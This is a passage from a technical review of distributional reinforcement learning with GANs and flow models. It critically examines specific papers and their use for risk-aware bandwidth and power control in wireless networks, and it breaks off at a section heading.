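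An agent can estimate any measure of risk from these samples. Out of 1,000 samples, about ten should be 10 ms, and the average of the ten slowest is an estimate of the CVaR at 1%. Generating samples takes far fewer resources than sending packets, but while more samples give a more precise picture of the generator's distribution, they can't correct errors in the tail it has learned.

### The Wasserstein GAN

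In the original GAN, from 2014, the discriminator outputs the probability that a sample is real. With the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how little the real and generated distributions overlap. The divergence is the same whenever they don't overlap, so the generator gets no gradient to learn from. For example, if real returns are always 0, a generator that always outputs 10 has the same divergence as one that always outputs 1. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is 10 for the first generator and 1 for the second.

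Finding the cheapest way to move probability is impractical for data such as images, so they used an equivalent formula, the dual form:

$$W(P,Q) = \max_{f:\ \text{slope} \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]$$

The function f gives every outcome a score, and its slope must stay between −1 and 1. The distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any such function can create between their average scores. Suppose P is the two-hop distribution and Q is a prediction of exactly 2.8 ms. The function that creates the largest gap is |x − 2.8|, which is 0 for the prediction and averages about 1.3 for the real delays, the same distance as the quantile formula gives. Without the slope limit, a steeper f would always create a larger gap, so there would be no maximum.

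In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator learns f and is usually called the critic, because it outputs a score rather than a probability. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update, using batches of 64 samples. Each critic update widens the gap in scores, and each generator update moves the generated samples towards higher scores. In the example, the score rises on both sides of 2.8 ms, so the generator can improve by moving some samples down towards 2 ms and others up towards 6 ms.

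The remaining problem is how to limit the critic's slope. Arjovsky and colleagues restricted every weight in the network to between −0.01 and 0.01, and themselves described this as "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that critics with restricted weights learned overly simple functions and ignored the higher moments of a distribution. Those moments include skewness, which can reveal a long tail. Their alternative, the gradient penalty, adds a term to the critic's loss:

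$$L = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{generated})] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{real})] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert\nabla f(\tilde{x})\rVert - 1)^2\right]$$

The point x̃ lies at a random position on the line between a real sample and a generated one. The penalty pushes the critic's slope there towards 1, instead of just keeping it below 1, because the best possible critic has a slope of 1 almost everywhere along such lines. With λ = 10, the method made GANs much easier to train. In a test of 200 random network designs on small images, 147 reached a moderate standard of image quality only with the new method, 42 reached it with both the new method and the original GAN, and none reached it only with the original.

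The penalty discourages steep slopes but doesn't forbid them. If real returns are always 0 and generated ones always d, the loss is lowest when the critic has a slope of 1 + d/(2λ). With λ = 10, the critic's estimate of the distance is 1.05 for returns 1 apart and 15 for returns 10 apart. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (2021) proves that a one-sided version of the penalty leads to a different distance, which weights the movement of probability more heavily where a lot of it has to pass.

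*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) confirms by experiment that the gradient penalty does not approximate the Wasserstein distance accurately. A method that approximated it much better produced worse images. The inaccuracy hardly matters for image generation, because people can judge images by looking at them, but an operator who wants to know how often a command will be late needs accurate probabilities.

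### Replacing the real data

An image GAN has a collection of real images to imitate. A reinforcement learning agent rarely has a comparable collection of complete returns for each state and action. In 2018 two research teams independently proposed using the distributional Bellman equation to supply the target samples. The critic compares

$$G(z \mid s,a) \quad\text{with}\quad r + \gamma\, G(z' \mid s',a')$$

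G is the generator, and z and z′ are separate draws of noise. The left side is a sampled return for the current state and action. The right side is the reward the agent has just received plus a discounted sample for the next state and action. The generator therefore produces both the samples and most of each target.

Suppose a packet takes 5 ms on the first hop. The generator outputs 1 ms for the relay, so the target for the source is 6 ms. If the generator's sample for the source is 2 ms, the critic learns to give 6 ms a higher score than 2 ms in this state, and the generator learns to produce 6 ms more often.

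The rewards are the only real data. At the relay, the packet has one hop left before the episode ends, so the target is the observed delay. Once the generator correctly predicts the delays from the relay, its targets for the source are also correct. C51 and QR-DQN learn the same way, and a GAN shares their weakness when unrecorded congestion slows both hops together.

### GAN Q-learning

Doan, Mazoure and Lyle (2018), in *GAN Q-learning*, used this idea to build an agent that chooses its own actions. It repeats four steps:

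1. It draws noise z, generates one sampled return for each action in the current state, and takes the action with the highest sample.
2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in memory.
3. It draws a batch from memory and calculates a target for each entry, y = r + γ max G(z | s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions. If the episode has ended, y is just r. It then updates the discriminator D.
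4. It updates the generator.

The two losses are

$$L_D = D(G(z \mid s,a)) - D(y) + \lambda\left(|\nabla D(\tilde{x})| - 1\right)^2, \qquad L_G = -D(G(z \mid s,a))$$

The discriminator also receives the state and action, so its score for a given return can depend on them. Doan and colleagues got better results with λ = 0.1 than with the usual 10. The smaller value loosens the slope limit so much that, by the formula above, the best discriminator for returns that are 1 apart would have a slope of 6.

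An agent that compares single samples can keep choosing an action with a lower mean return, a problem that C51 and QR-DQN avoid by comparing means. In the Thompson sampling example, the agent could take a sure return of 1, but half the time it chose an even chance of 0 or 1.8, which has a mean of only 0.9. Doan and colleagues regard this randomness as built-in exploration that fades as the generator learns to separate the actions, but it doesn't fade when the returns themselves are random.

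The maximum also distorts the targets. For the state before this choice, with no reward and no discounting, the target is 1 when the gamble's sample is 0, and 1.8 when the sample is 1.8. These targets average 1.4, although no policy can average more than 1. The targets never include a return of 0, even though the agent gets 0 in a quarter of episodes, so an agent that used these distributions to measure risk would miss the bad outcome.

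Doan and colleagues compared their agent with ordinary Q-learning and a simple distributional version on three small tasks. The table shows the average reward per episode over ten runs of 300 episodes.

| Task | Q-learning | Distributional Q-learning | GAN Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 426.6 | 427.3 | 398.9 |
| Ten-state chain with two goals | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| 6 × 6 gridworld | −8.1 | −8.2 | −11.7 |

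The GAN agent was slightly better on the chain, about 6% worse on the two-state task, and clearly worse on the gridworld. The agent loses a point for each step in the gridworld, and its average loss there was 45% larger. Doan and colleagues describe the results as on a par with the simpler methods, which overstates the agent's performance. Part of the gap comes from slow learning, because the averages include the early episodes. The agent did eventually find the shortest path through the gridworld.

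The paper reports that the agent could learn the best policy and outperform DQN on the pole-balancing and pendulum tasks, with five runs of each, though it was sometimes unstable. It shows these results only as learning curves. None of the experiments measured how closely the generated returns matched the returns the agent received.

### A coin flip worth 0.71

Doan and colleagues also show how their method can choose the wrong action even after training has settled. The agent can take a sure reward slightly above 0.5 or a fair coin flip that pays 0 or 1. The sure reward is better because the coin flip averages 0.5. In this example, the generator can output only a single value q for each action, and the discriminator can compute only functions of the form D(x) = mx², where m is a number it learns.

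This discriminator can separate the generated returns from the real ones only if their squares have different averages. The coin flip's squares are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If the generator outputs the true mean, q = 0.5, its square is 0.25, so the discriminator can tell the two apart and push q upwards. It stops being able to when

$$q^2 = 0.5, \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

For the sure reward, q settles at the correct value, just above 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip, and would prefer it to any sure reward below 0.71.

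Both restrictions contribute to the error. A perfect critic would not help a generator limited to one value, because every q between 0 and 1 is the same Wasserstein distance, 0.5, from the coin flip. A flexible generator isn't enough either, because a quadratic discriminator can't distinguish the true distribution from any other with the same average square. In the two-hop example, the squared delay averages 0.81 × 4 + 0.18 × 36 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.72. A generator that always output 3.27 ms would match that average and predict no late packets. Real networks are far more flexible, but a GAN can still get wrong any feature of the distribution that its discriminator fails to detect.

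### The Bellman GAN

*Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN* (Freirich, Meir and Tamar, 2018) addresses a narrower task. Its algorithm learns the return distribution of a fixed policy, such as a controller that engineers have already designed, and doesn't choose actions itself. This removes the maximum, because the next action a′ is the one that the policy takes.

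The algorithm follows the policy and stores each state, action, reward, next state and next action. For each stored entry it generates a pair of samples:

$$x = G(z \mid s,a), \qquad x' = r + \gamma\, G(z' \mid s',a')$$

The algorithm updates the critic five times with the loss f(x) − f(x′) plus the gradient penalty, then the generator once with the loss f(x′) − f(x). The generator can reduce its loss by changing either sample. After a slow first hop, for example, it can raise its prediction for the source or lower its prediction for the relay. Training therefore relies on the delays observed on the last hop to keep the relay's prediction from drifting.

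Freirich and colleagues also suggest using a DQN to learn the mean, which is an easier problem, and having the generator add the spread around it.

The clearest advantage of a GAN is that it can handle several rewards at once. For a single return, it isn't obvious why an algorithm needs a critic, since sorting two sets of samples and comparing them in order gives the Wasserstein distance between them. Sorting doesn't work when each return is a list of numbers. A C51-style grid with 51 values for each of eight rewards would need 51⁸ cells, or about 46 trillion, while a generator needs only eight outputs.

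To test this, the researchers built a maze of four rooms, each with two types of reward. An agent moved at random and usually stayed in one room for a long time because the passages were narrow. After 1,500 episodes of 350 steps, the generator's samples from the centre of the maze fell into distinct groups, each with high returns for the two rewards of a single room. Eight separate distributions, one for each reward, would have shown how much of each reward to expect but not which rewards came together. For Bista's drone, a model like this could show whether long delays and battery drain occur in the same episodes. However, the maze results are plots of samples, and Freirich and colleagues report no numerical comparison with the true distribution.

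The second experiment used the GAN to guide exploration. The agent received a bonus for transitions that would cause a large change in the generator, which were assumed to be the ones it predicted badly. The generator learned to predict both the next state and the return, so a bad prediction of either could earn a bonus. The agent was tested on a simulated mountain, where reaching the top takes 20 steps by the south face, for 1 point, or 10 steps by the north face, for 10 points. A wrong action on the north face can send the agent back by up to four steps. Over 100 runs, agents with larger bonuses visited the north face more often and had higher average returns than an ordinary DQN that acted at random 5% of the time. Here too, a DQN chose actions by their mean returns.

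Freirich and colleagues note that GAN Q-learning showed no significant improvement over conventional distributional methods, and their own paper shows no such improvement for single rewards either.

### Moving targets and oscillation

In both of these algorithms, the targets change whenever the generator does, unlike the fixed images used to train an image GAN. In GAN Q-learning, the targets also change with the policy. A common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the generator that produces the targets and changes only occasionally. Doan and colleagues needed one for the pendulum task, where rewards are sparse.

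A target network turns training into a series of ordinary GAN problems, but the generator must end each one close to its target. An exact Bellman update reduces the error to γ times its previous size. If GAN training adds an error of up to e in each round, the total can reach e/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 ms per round could grow to 1 ms with γ = 0.9 and to 10 ms with γ = 0.99.

GANs can also fail to settle on targets that never move. Suppose the true return is always 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the critic is f(x) = ψx. With a step size of h and simultaneous updates, training gives

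$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - h\theta$$

Training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, with h = 0.1. The critic's slope ψ becomes negative, so lower returns get higher scores and the generator lowers θ. When θ reaches 0, after about 16 updates, ψ is still strongly negative, so θ keeps falling to about −1.2. By then the slope has reversed, and θ climbs back past 0 to about 1.4. Each swing is wider than the last. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves for a wider class of GANs that, with very small steps and no penalty, training on this problem cycles and never converges.

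The gradient penalty does not solve this. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that a Wasserstein GAN with the penalty also fails to converge on the one-number problem if the learning rate and the number of updates per round are fixed. In this example, the penalty is lowest when ψ is 1 or −1. Even when θ is exactly right, the critic therefore has a slope, and the slope pushes θ away again. (For the same reason, Freirich and colleagues' exploration bonus might not vanish in places that the generator already predicts well.)

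More careful training may help, for example by keeping the critic close to optimal. Doan and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate, and on the pole-balancing task they found that more updates of both networks made training stable. But if the oscillation persists, the estimated probability of a late packet depends on when the engineer stops training.

### Bias from small batches

A network that minimises the Wasserstein distance to one packet at a time can learn to give slow hops zero probability. Larger batches reduce this problem but don't remove it. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that for any batch size, there are distributions for which the average sample gradient differs from the true gradient by at least 0.27. There are also random outcomes for which the distribution that best fits the samples,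 on average, puts all its probability on a single outcome.

Suppose 1% of packets stall, and a network has to estimate this probability from batches of 64. If its estimate is μ and k packets in a batch stall, the Wasserstein distance between the prediction and the batch is proportional to |μ − k/64|. The average distance is smallest when μ is the median of k/64, so the network would learn μ = 0, because 53% of batches contain no stalls. With batches of 69, slightly more than half contain a stall, and the estimate rises to 1/69, or 1.4%. For an event that affects one packet in 100,000, the estimate stays at 0 until the batches contain about 69,000 packets.

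The Cramér distance avoids this bias by squaring the difference between cumulative probabilities:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F_P(x) - F_Q(x)\right)^2 dx$$

Here F(x) is the probability of an outcome of x or less. In the example, this distance is proportional to (μ − k/64)², whose average is lowest when μ equals the mean of k/64, so the network learns the correct 1%. Bellman updates also still converge under the Cramér distance, although its square root shrinks by a factor of √γ per update instead of γ. In a test of predicting a song's release year from its audio features, training on the Cramér distance gave more accurate predictions than training on the sampled Wasserstein distance, and even a lower Wasserstein distance on new data.

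It is less clear how badly the bias affects a Wasserstein GAN. The calculation above assumes that the distance is recomputed for each batch, whereas a critic carries over what it learned from earlier batches. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues accept that the bias seems to disappear if the critic trains on enough samples, but conjecture that it remains for any fixed number. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) explains that the generator's gradients are unbiased if the critic is fixed, and that the bias arises because the critic is estimated from limited data and so differs from the best possible one. Both GAN algorithms for reinforcement learning train their critics on limited data, and neither paper measures the resulting bias.

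### From GANs to flow matching

In *IGN*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a discriminator to IQN. Their algorithm passes IQN's estimated quantiles to the discriminator and trains on both the resulting GAN loss and the quantile regression loss. They claim state-of-the-art performance on 57 Atari games, but present example plots and no table of scores. In the plots, IGN reaches the same final reward as IQN in fewer training steps, but each step takes more computation, so training may not be faster overall. They also say the algorithm supports risk-sensitive policies, but report no separate risk measure for them.

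More recent work generates returns without a discriminator. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity that gradually carries random noise to a sampled return. To train it, the algorithm draws a noise value ε, a target return y and a time t between 0 and 1. It then takes the point on the straight line between them and trains the network's velocity v to match the direction of the line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,y, \qquad L = \left(v(z_t, t) - (y-\varepsilon)\right)^2$$

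For example, if the noise is −0.5 and the target delay is 6 ms, the velocity should be 6.5 everywhere along the line. Where many lines cross, the network learns their average velocity. To generate a return, the agent starts from new noise and follows the learned velocities in small steps. The loss is an ordinary squared error, so training doesn't require balancing two networks against each other.

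*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with the distributional Bellman equation. Its main loss trains the velocity for the current state to match the velocity at the corresponding point for the next state. This loss alone can produce a useless solution, such as zero velocity everywhere, so the paper adds a second loss, which is the formula above with y equal to the reward plus a discounted sample for the next state. The average velocity at time 0 equals the mean return, so the agent can calculate the mean directly from those velocities.

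Dong and colleagues checked the learned distribution on a simulated robot that had to close a window and a drawer, comparing generated returns with those from 5,000 episodes. The Wasserstein distance was about a third of that for the better of two rivals, C51 and a quantile method called CODAC. C51 produced a noisy distribution with several false peaks, while CODAC's had only one. Neither GAN paper offers as direct a check for single returns. But the 5,000 episodes came from a different agent's policy, so the test mixes the accuracy of the distribution with how well each method copes with unfamiliar behaviour. A small Wasserstein distance is also weak evidence that the tail is accurate.

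When learning from stored data, Value Flows was among the best methods in 9 of 11 groups of robotics tasks. In one group of puzzles, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 30% for the next best method. In these tests, actions were chosen by their mean return.

A separate test measured risk in a machine-replacement problem with 11 states, where the agent decides at each stage whether to replace a machine. Never replacing it has the best average return but leads to a highly variable reward at the end, so the policy with the best CVaR at 10% replaces it just before then. Each method learned from 100,000 stored transitions, and the results cover four runs. Value Flows and IQN both reached the best CVaR after about 600 training updates. C51 had not reached it after 5,000, and ordinary Q-learning settled on the policy with the best average return.

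This test shows that a flow model can support decisions based on CVaR, but not that it is better than IQN, an older method that did equally well. The problem is also small, and its rewards follow bell curves, so a model can learn the worst 10% of returns without finding a rare failure that has a separate cause.

Other groups have since developed flow models of returns, including *FlowCritic* (2025) and *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a weakness in the standard training method, which pairs noise with returns at random, so the same noise value can go with a low return in one update and a high return in the next. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these models as largely untested for online learning, where the return distribution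 keeps shifting as the agent improves. Some early evidence comes from Value Flows, which improved on all six tasks where it continued to train online after learning from stored data.

GANs now appear rare in general research on return distributions. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) describes adversarial training as a feature of earlier sample-based methods and presents flow matching as its replacement. Debes and Tuytelaars still use a network that turns noise into returns, but they train it by comparing sets of samples. GANs had more influence in wireless networking, where researchers adapted them for algorithms such as GAN-DDQN.

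## Generative adversarial networks in wireless network control

Wireless researchers use GANs in two ways. In the first, the generator learns from rewards to produce samples of returns, and it runs every time the agent chooses an action so that the agent can use the samples to compare its options. In the second, the generator learns from recordings of real traffic to produce traffic and radio conditions, which are used to train a controller before it runs a network. This generator can be switched off after training.

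Return generators and traffic generators also fail differently. Suppose a link occasionally stalls under heavy load. An agent whose return generator omits the stalls underestimates the risk of using that link. If the traffic generator omits the heavy load, the agent never trains on it, however well it estimates everything else.

The different uses of GANs in wireless control are easy to confuse. GAN-DDQN, the main wireless algorithm that generates returns, learns while it controls its simulated network and explores at random like an ordinary DQN. *Prediction-based Hybrid Slicing Framework for Service Level Agreement Guarantee in Mobility Scenarios* (2022) wrongly describes it as a way to train a DQN offline and so limit the harm from random exploration.

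### Three services on one base station

Hua, Li and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-powered Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Network Slicing*, designed GAN-DDQN to divide bandwidth among network slices. These are virtual networks that share the same equipment but each carry one type of service. The simulated base station has 100 users within 40 metres and three slices:

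| | Voice calls | Video | URLLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Average gap between a user's packets | 80 ms | 6 ms | 180 ms |
| Packet size | 40 bytes | 100 bytes on average | 6.4 to 32 kB |
| Required data rate | 51 kb/s | 100 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s |
| Latency limit | 10 ms | 10 ms | 1 ms |

The state is the number of packets that recently arrived in each slice. The action is the bandwidth that each slice gets for the next second, in blocks of either 1 MHz or 200 kHz. Within a slice, users take turns in slots of 0.5 ms. The paper gives the total bandwidth as 10 MHz in one place and 20 MHz in another. With 200 kHz blocks and at least one block for each slice, the agent has 1,176 possible actions at 10 MHz and 4,851 at 20 MHz. In *Digital Twin-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Networks Slicing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) reused the network design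 on the same task with 20 MHz and 4,851 actions.

After each second, the agent receives a score called the utility:

$$J = \alpha\,\mathrm{SE} + \sum_n \beta_n\,\mathrm{SSR}_n$$

SE is the spectrum efficiency, the sum of all users' data rates divided by the total bandwidth. SSR_n is the satisfaction ratio of slice n, the share of its packets that meet both the rate and latency requirements. In the main experiments, α is 0.01 and every β is 1.

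The satisfaction ratio is an average of yes-or-no outcomes, so an ordinary agent could learn it without a return distribution. Hua and colleagues wanted the distribution because random noise in both parts of the utility can make a DQN overestimate or underestimate an action's mean, and they expected a distributional agent to estimate it better.

### How GAN-DDQN learns

The generator takes in the state and random numbers τ between 0 and 1. It processes them separately, multiplies the results together as IQN does, and outputs a fixed number of sampled returns for every action. Hua and colleagues call these samples particles. A target network, here called the target generator, supplies the samples to imitate. The algorithm works as follows:

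1. It averages each action's particles and takes the action with the highest average, apart from occasional random choices.
2. It converts the utility into a reward r and stores the state, action, reward and next state.
3. For each stored entry, it finds the next action a* with the highest average according to the target generator Ĝ, and calculates target particles y = r + γĜ(s′, a*, τ).
4. It trains the discriminator D and the generator G in turn, using losses of the same form as GAN Q-learning's.

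The agent compares averages, whereas GAN Q-learning compares single samples. It therefore ranks two actions with the same mean equally, even if one occasionally leads to disaster. An engineer could calculate CVaR from the particles instead, but Hua and colleagues did not test this.

Another weakness is that their losses, as written, give the discriminator only the particles, without the state or action they belong to. Suppose a quiet state always returns 10, a busy one always returns 0, and both are equally common. A generator that swapped the two returns would produce the same overall mixture, so the discriminator could not detect the mistake. GAN Q-learning prevents this by also giving the discriminator the state and action.

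The paper also overstates the theory when it calls the update for an agent whose policy is still improving a strict contraction in Wasserstein distance. The known proof covers only a fixed policy, as the paper states a few sentences earlier.

### Reducing the utility to three values

GAN-DDQN trained poorly on the raw utility. Hua and colleagues attribute this to targets that move too far for the generator to follow. With γ = 0.9, for example, a steady utility of 6.5 gives a discounted return of 65, so a generator that starts near 0 must raise its output by about 65. They support this explanation by analysing a GAN whose generator outputs a single number, where the generator needs more updates when the true value jumps further.

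Their remedy, reward clipping, reduces the utility to three values. With small URLLC packets, the thresholds are 6.5 and 4.5:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } J \ge 6.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } 4.5 < J < 6.5 \\ -1 & \text{if } J \le 4.5 \end{cases}$$

Clipping keeps returns between −10 and 10 if γ is 0.9, and GAN-DDQN performed much better with it than without it. But clipping gives the same reward to a second with a utility of 4.4 and a second in which every service fails, so the learned distribution can show how often bad seconds occur, but not how bad they are. Shifting and rescaling the utility would also have kept returns small while preserving this information, but Hua and colleagues compared clipping only with the raw utility.

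The thresholds also apply to the total utility rather than to lateness. The three satisfaction ratios add up to at most 3, so the reward can be 1 only if spectrum efficiency contributes at least 3.5. If every packet meets its terms and the spectrum efficiency is 340, the utility is 3.4 + 3 = 6.4 and the reward is 0. If half the URLLC packets fail but the efficiency rises to 400, the utility is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and the reward is 1.

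The efficiency formula increases the incentive to make this trade because it calculates each user's rate as if that user had the slice's whole bandwidth, then adds up the rates. For equally strong signals, a megahertz therefore counts almost six times as much in the video slice, which has 46 users, as in the URLLC slice, which has eight.

Zhang and colleagues describe their reward as the same as Hua and colleagues', but it differs. It is 0 when the utility is below a first threshold, 1 between that threshold and a second, and rises with the utility above the second. A tail objective needs to measure how bad the bad seconds are, but this reward gives them all 0 and distinguishes only among the good ones.

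### The dueling version

Each GAN-DDQN update uses the particles of only one action, while the generator may produce particles for thousands of actions. Dueling GAN-DDQN makes better use of the data because its generator outputs one set of particles for the state and a single number for each action. This number, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse that action is. An action's value is the mean of the state's particles plus the action's advantage.

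The discriminator now compares only the state's particles with their targets, so it gives the advantages nothing to learn from. Hua and colleagues therefore add an ordinary squared error to the generator's loss:

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[D(G_v(s,\tau))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{Q} - Q\right)^2$$

G_v produces the state's particles, Q is the current estimate of the action's value, and Q̂ is its target. The squared error compares the estimate for each state and action with its own target, so it would detect the swap of the quiet and busy states. This may partly explain why the dueling version performed better, though Hua and colleagues did not test the two terms separately.

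The dueling version is less suited to managing risk because it has only one distribution for each state, which each action's advantage shifts up or down. Suppose the state's particles are −2, 0 and 2, and two actions have advantages of 1 and 0.5. Adding the advantages gives −1, 1 and 3 for one action and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 for the other. The action with the higher mean is also better at every quantile, so maximising CVaR would lead to the same choices as maximising the mean. The model could not represent Bista's drone, for which moving has the higher mean but hovering has the better tail.

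Even the state's distribution is a rough estimate. The algorithm builds it from stored actions, including those of earlier policies, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not find the distribution for the best policy. They accepted this because an exact calculation would take much longer.

### Results against DQN

The simulations compared the two GAN agents with a DQN and with hard slicing, which always gives each service a third of the bandwidth. They ran for 10,000 simulated seconds with 1 MHz blocks and for 20,000 with 200 kHz blocks.

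With small URLLC packets and 1 MHz blocks, the three learning agents achieved similar utilities, and all did much better than hard slicing. Voice and URLLC reached 100% satisfaction with every agent. For video, both GAN agents got close to 100% after about 5,000 seconds, while the DQN's satisfaction never settled. The differences were larger with 200 kHz blocks. The GAN agents ended with nearly 100% satisfaction for all three services and a higher utility than with 1 MHz blocks. The DQN's utility fell slightly, and its voice service was unstable because it gave voice too little bandwidth.

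This is reasonable evidence that the GAN agents learned better policies than the DQN when they had many actions to choose from, but it doesn't show that the GAN was responsible. Hua and colleagues did not compare the agents with C51, QR-DQN or IQN. A comparison with IQN in particular would have shown whether the discriminator adds anything, since IQN's network combines states and random numbers in the same way.

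A satisfaction ratio near 100% also doesn't establish URLLC-level reliability. Eight users who each send a packet every 180 ms produce about 44 packets a second, so one late packet lowers that second's ratio to about 98%. At 99.9% reliability, a packet is late about every 23 seconds, and at 99.999%, about every 38 minutes. Hua and colleagues report the ratios as training curves, on which these two reliability levels would be hard to distinguish. They don't report how late the late packets were or compare the particles with the returns the agent received.

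In another experiment, the URLLC packets were much larger, at 0.3 to 0.7 MB. The dueling agent had by far the highest utility, and the DQN did worse than hard slicing. But the dueling agent achieved this utility by letting URLLC packets fail to raise spectrum efficiency. Hua and colleagues then raised the weight of URLLC satisfaction from 1 to 6 and that of video from 1 to 4. With these weights, the agent served URLLC well and kept the other two services at 100%, though spectrum efficiency fell.

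The agent's original behaviour was correct for the utility it had to maximise. A more accurate return distribution would not have protected URLLC, because the weights put only a small penalty on its failures. The numbers in this experiment are also inconsistent. A 0.3 MB packet needs 2.4 Gb/s to arrive within 1 ms. Even with all 20 MHz, that is 120 bits per second per hertz, and the paper's rate formula would require a signal about 2¹²⁰ times as strong as the noise. Either a published setting is wrong or the simulator treats delay differently from the paper.

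### A controller with self-adjusting penalties

Taleb Zadeh Kasgari and colleagues used a GAN to expose a controller to overloads. Their simulated base station serves 20 users in a square 500 metres wide. It divides 45 MHz of bandwidth into 250 blocks of 180 kHz, and must use as little power as possible while delivering enough packets on time.

If each block goes to one user, there are 20²⁵⁰ ways to assign them, far too many for an agent to compare. The agent therefore chooses only a data rate for each user. A conventional optimiser then assigns blocks and power to achieve those rates with minimal power. With 180 kHz blocks, it delivered rates within 1% of those requested.

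The state contains the number of packets for each user, their average length and the strength of each radio link. The reward is

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,(1-\rho_i) - \alpha P$$

Here ρ_i is the measured share of user i's packets that arrive on time, P is the total power, and α sets the cost of power. The weight w_i changes after every time slot:

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\{w_i + \rho^* - \rho_i,\; 0\}$$

where ρ* is the required reliability. If the requirement is 99.99% and only 99% of a user's packets arrive on time, the user's weight rises by 0.0099. After a slot with no late packets, it falls by only 0.0001, so one bad slot takes 99 perfect ones to undo.

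This method gives each user a separate, adjustable penalty weight for lateness. Taleb Zadeh Kasgari and colleagues prove that if the weights settle, every user gets the required reliability. The proof doesn't show that the weights will settle, and they keep growing if the network is too overloaded to meet the requirement.

The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that maximises expected reward. It does not model the return distribution or optimise a tail objective. This design is reasonable because the reliability requirement limits an expected value. Its weakness is the agent's lack of experience. If the agent first encounters an overload in a live network, it has to learn by making mistakes there.

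### Making simulated traffic realistic

Overloads are easy to simulate, but an agent trained on crude simulations may do badly in a real network. Recordings of real traffic contain few overloads. The GAN therefore combines simulated and real data. Its generator, called the refiner, starts from simulated data instead of noise and adjusts the packet sizes, the gaps between packets and the radio conditions until they look real. An earlier project used the same idea to make synthetic images of eyes more realistic.

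If z is a simulated sample and F(z) is its refined version, the discriminator D learns to distinguish refined samples from real ones, x, by maximising

$$f = \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(F(z)))]$$

The refiner minimises

$$f + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert F(z) - z\rVert\right]$$

The second term penalises large changes, so an overload should still be an overload after refinement. Equivalently, one can set a limit ε on the average change. Taleb Zadeh Kasgari and colleagues prove that ε cannot be smaller than the distance between the average simulated sample and the average refined one. If simulated packets are 200 microseconds apart on average and refined ones are 300 apart, ε must be at least 100 microseconds.

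The two goals conflict. A refiner that matched the real data perfectly would produce overloads only as often as they really occur, which would defeat its purpose. One that changed nothing would keep all the overloads but leave the data unrealistic. The paper's own comparison shows a compromise, with gaps between packets that have a similar distribution to the real ones but tend to be shorter, although the paper in places describes the refined data as indistinguishable from real traffic.

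The overloads come from the engineer's simulation settings, and the GAN only makes them more realistic. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Radio Resource Allocation and Management* (2021) is too optimistic in crediting GANs with exposing agents to unpredicted, rare events and eliminating biases in the data. A GAN trained only on recordings has no information about kinds of failure absent from them, and the refiner's training discourages samples that look unlike the recordings.

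### Recovery from an overload

The main test compared four agents in a network with 10 users. One had trained on refined overloads mixed with real data, one on the same kind of overload without refinement, and one on real data only, while the fourth had no prior training. At epoch 100, the researchers switched the network to larger packets with shorter gaps between them. The agent trained on refined overloads recovered almost at once, about 60 epochs sooner than any of the others.

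The agent trained on unrefined overloads is a useful comparison because it recovered slowly despite having encountered similar conditions in training. But the successful agent differed from it in two ways, since its overloads were refined and its training data also included real traffic. The study had no agent trained on both real traffic and unrefined overloads, so it did not isolate the GAN's contribution.

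The overload was also fairly mild. The simulation used an average packet length of 350 bytes and an average gap of 200 microseconds, or 14 Mb/s for each user. According to the paper, 20% of gaps in the real data are shorter than this and 22% of packets are longer. If lengths and gaps are independent, about 4% of real packets are more extreme in both respects. It is rarer for every user to sustain this load at once, but the test is still far from events that affect one packet in 100,000.

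The real data had also lost much of its variability. The recordings contained only averages for each session, so the researchers generated individual packets from a session's average packet size and gap. A session that sends 100 packets in 10 ms and then pauses for 10 ms has an average gap of 200 microseconds, the same as one that spreads those packets evenly over 20 ms, even though it sends them twice as fast during the burst. Averages therefore hide the bursts that cause queues and long delays.

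The experiment supports the conclusion that training an agent in advance on an expected kind of overload can remove a dangerous period of learning. It doesn't show that the agent can handle surprises, because it had trained on the kind of overload it later faced.

The paper also reports that the system can deliver 99.99% of packets in less than 1.5 ms. That leaves ten times as many late packets as the 3GPP target of 99.999% within 1 ms, although the 3GPP target is for small packets and covers only the radio link. The 99.99% result comes from a test of how bandwidth affects delay. The test did not include agents without GAN training, so it provides little evidence of the GAN's contribution. Performance also depended heavily on load. With purely synthetic traffic, the system delivered 99% of packets within 4.2 ms at 1 Mb/s per user, but needed 24.5 ms at 10 Mb/s.

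### Learning a model of the network

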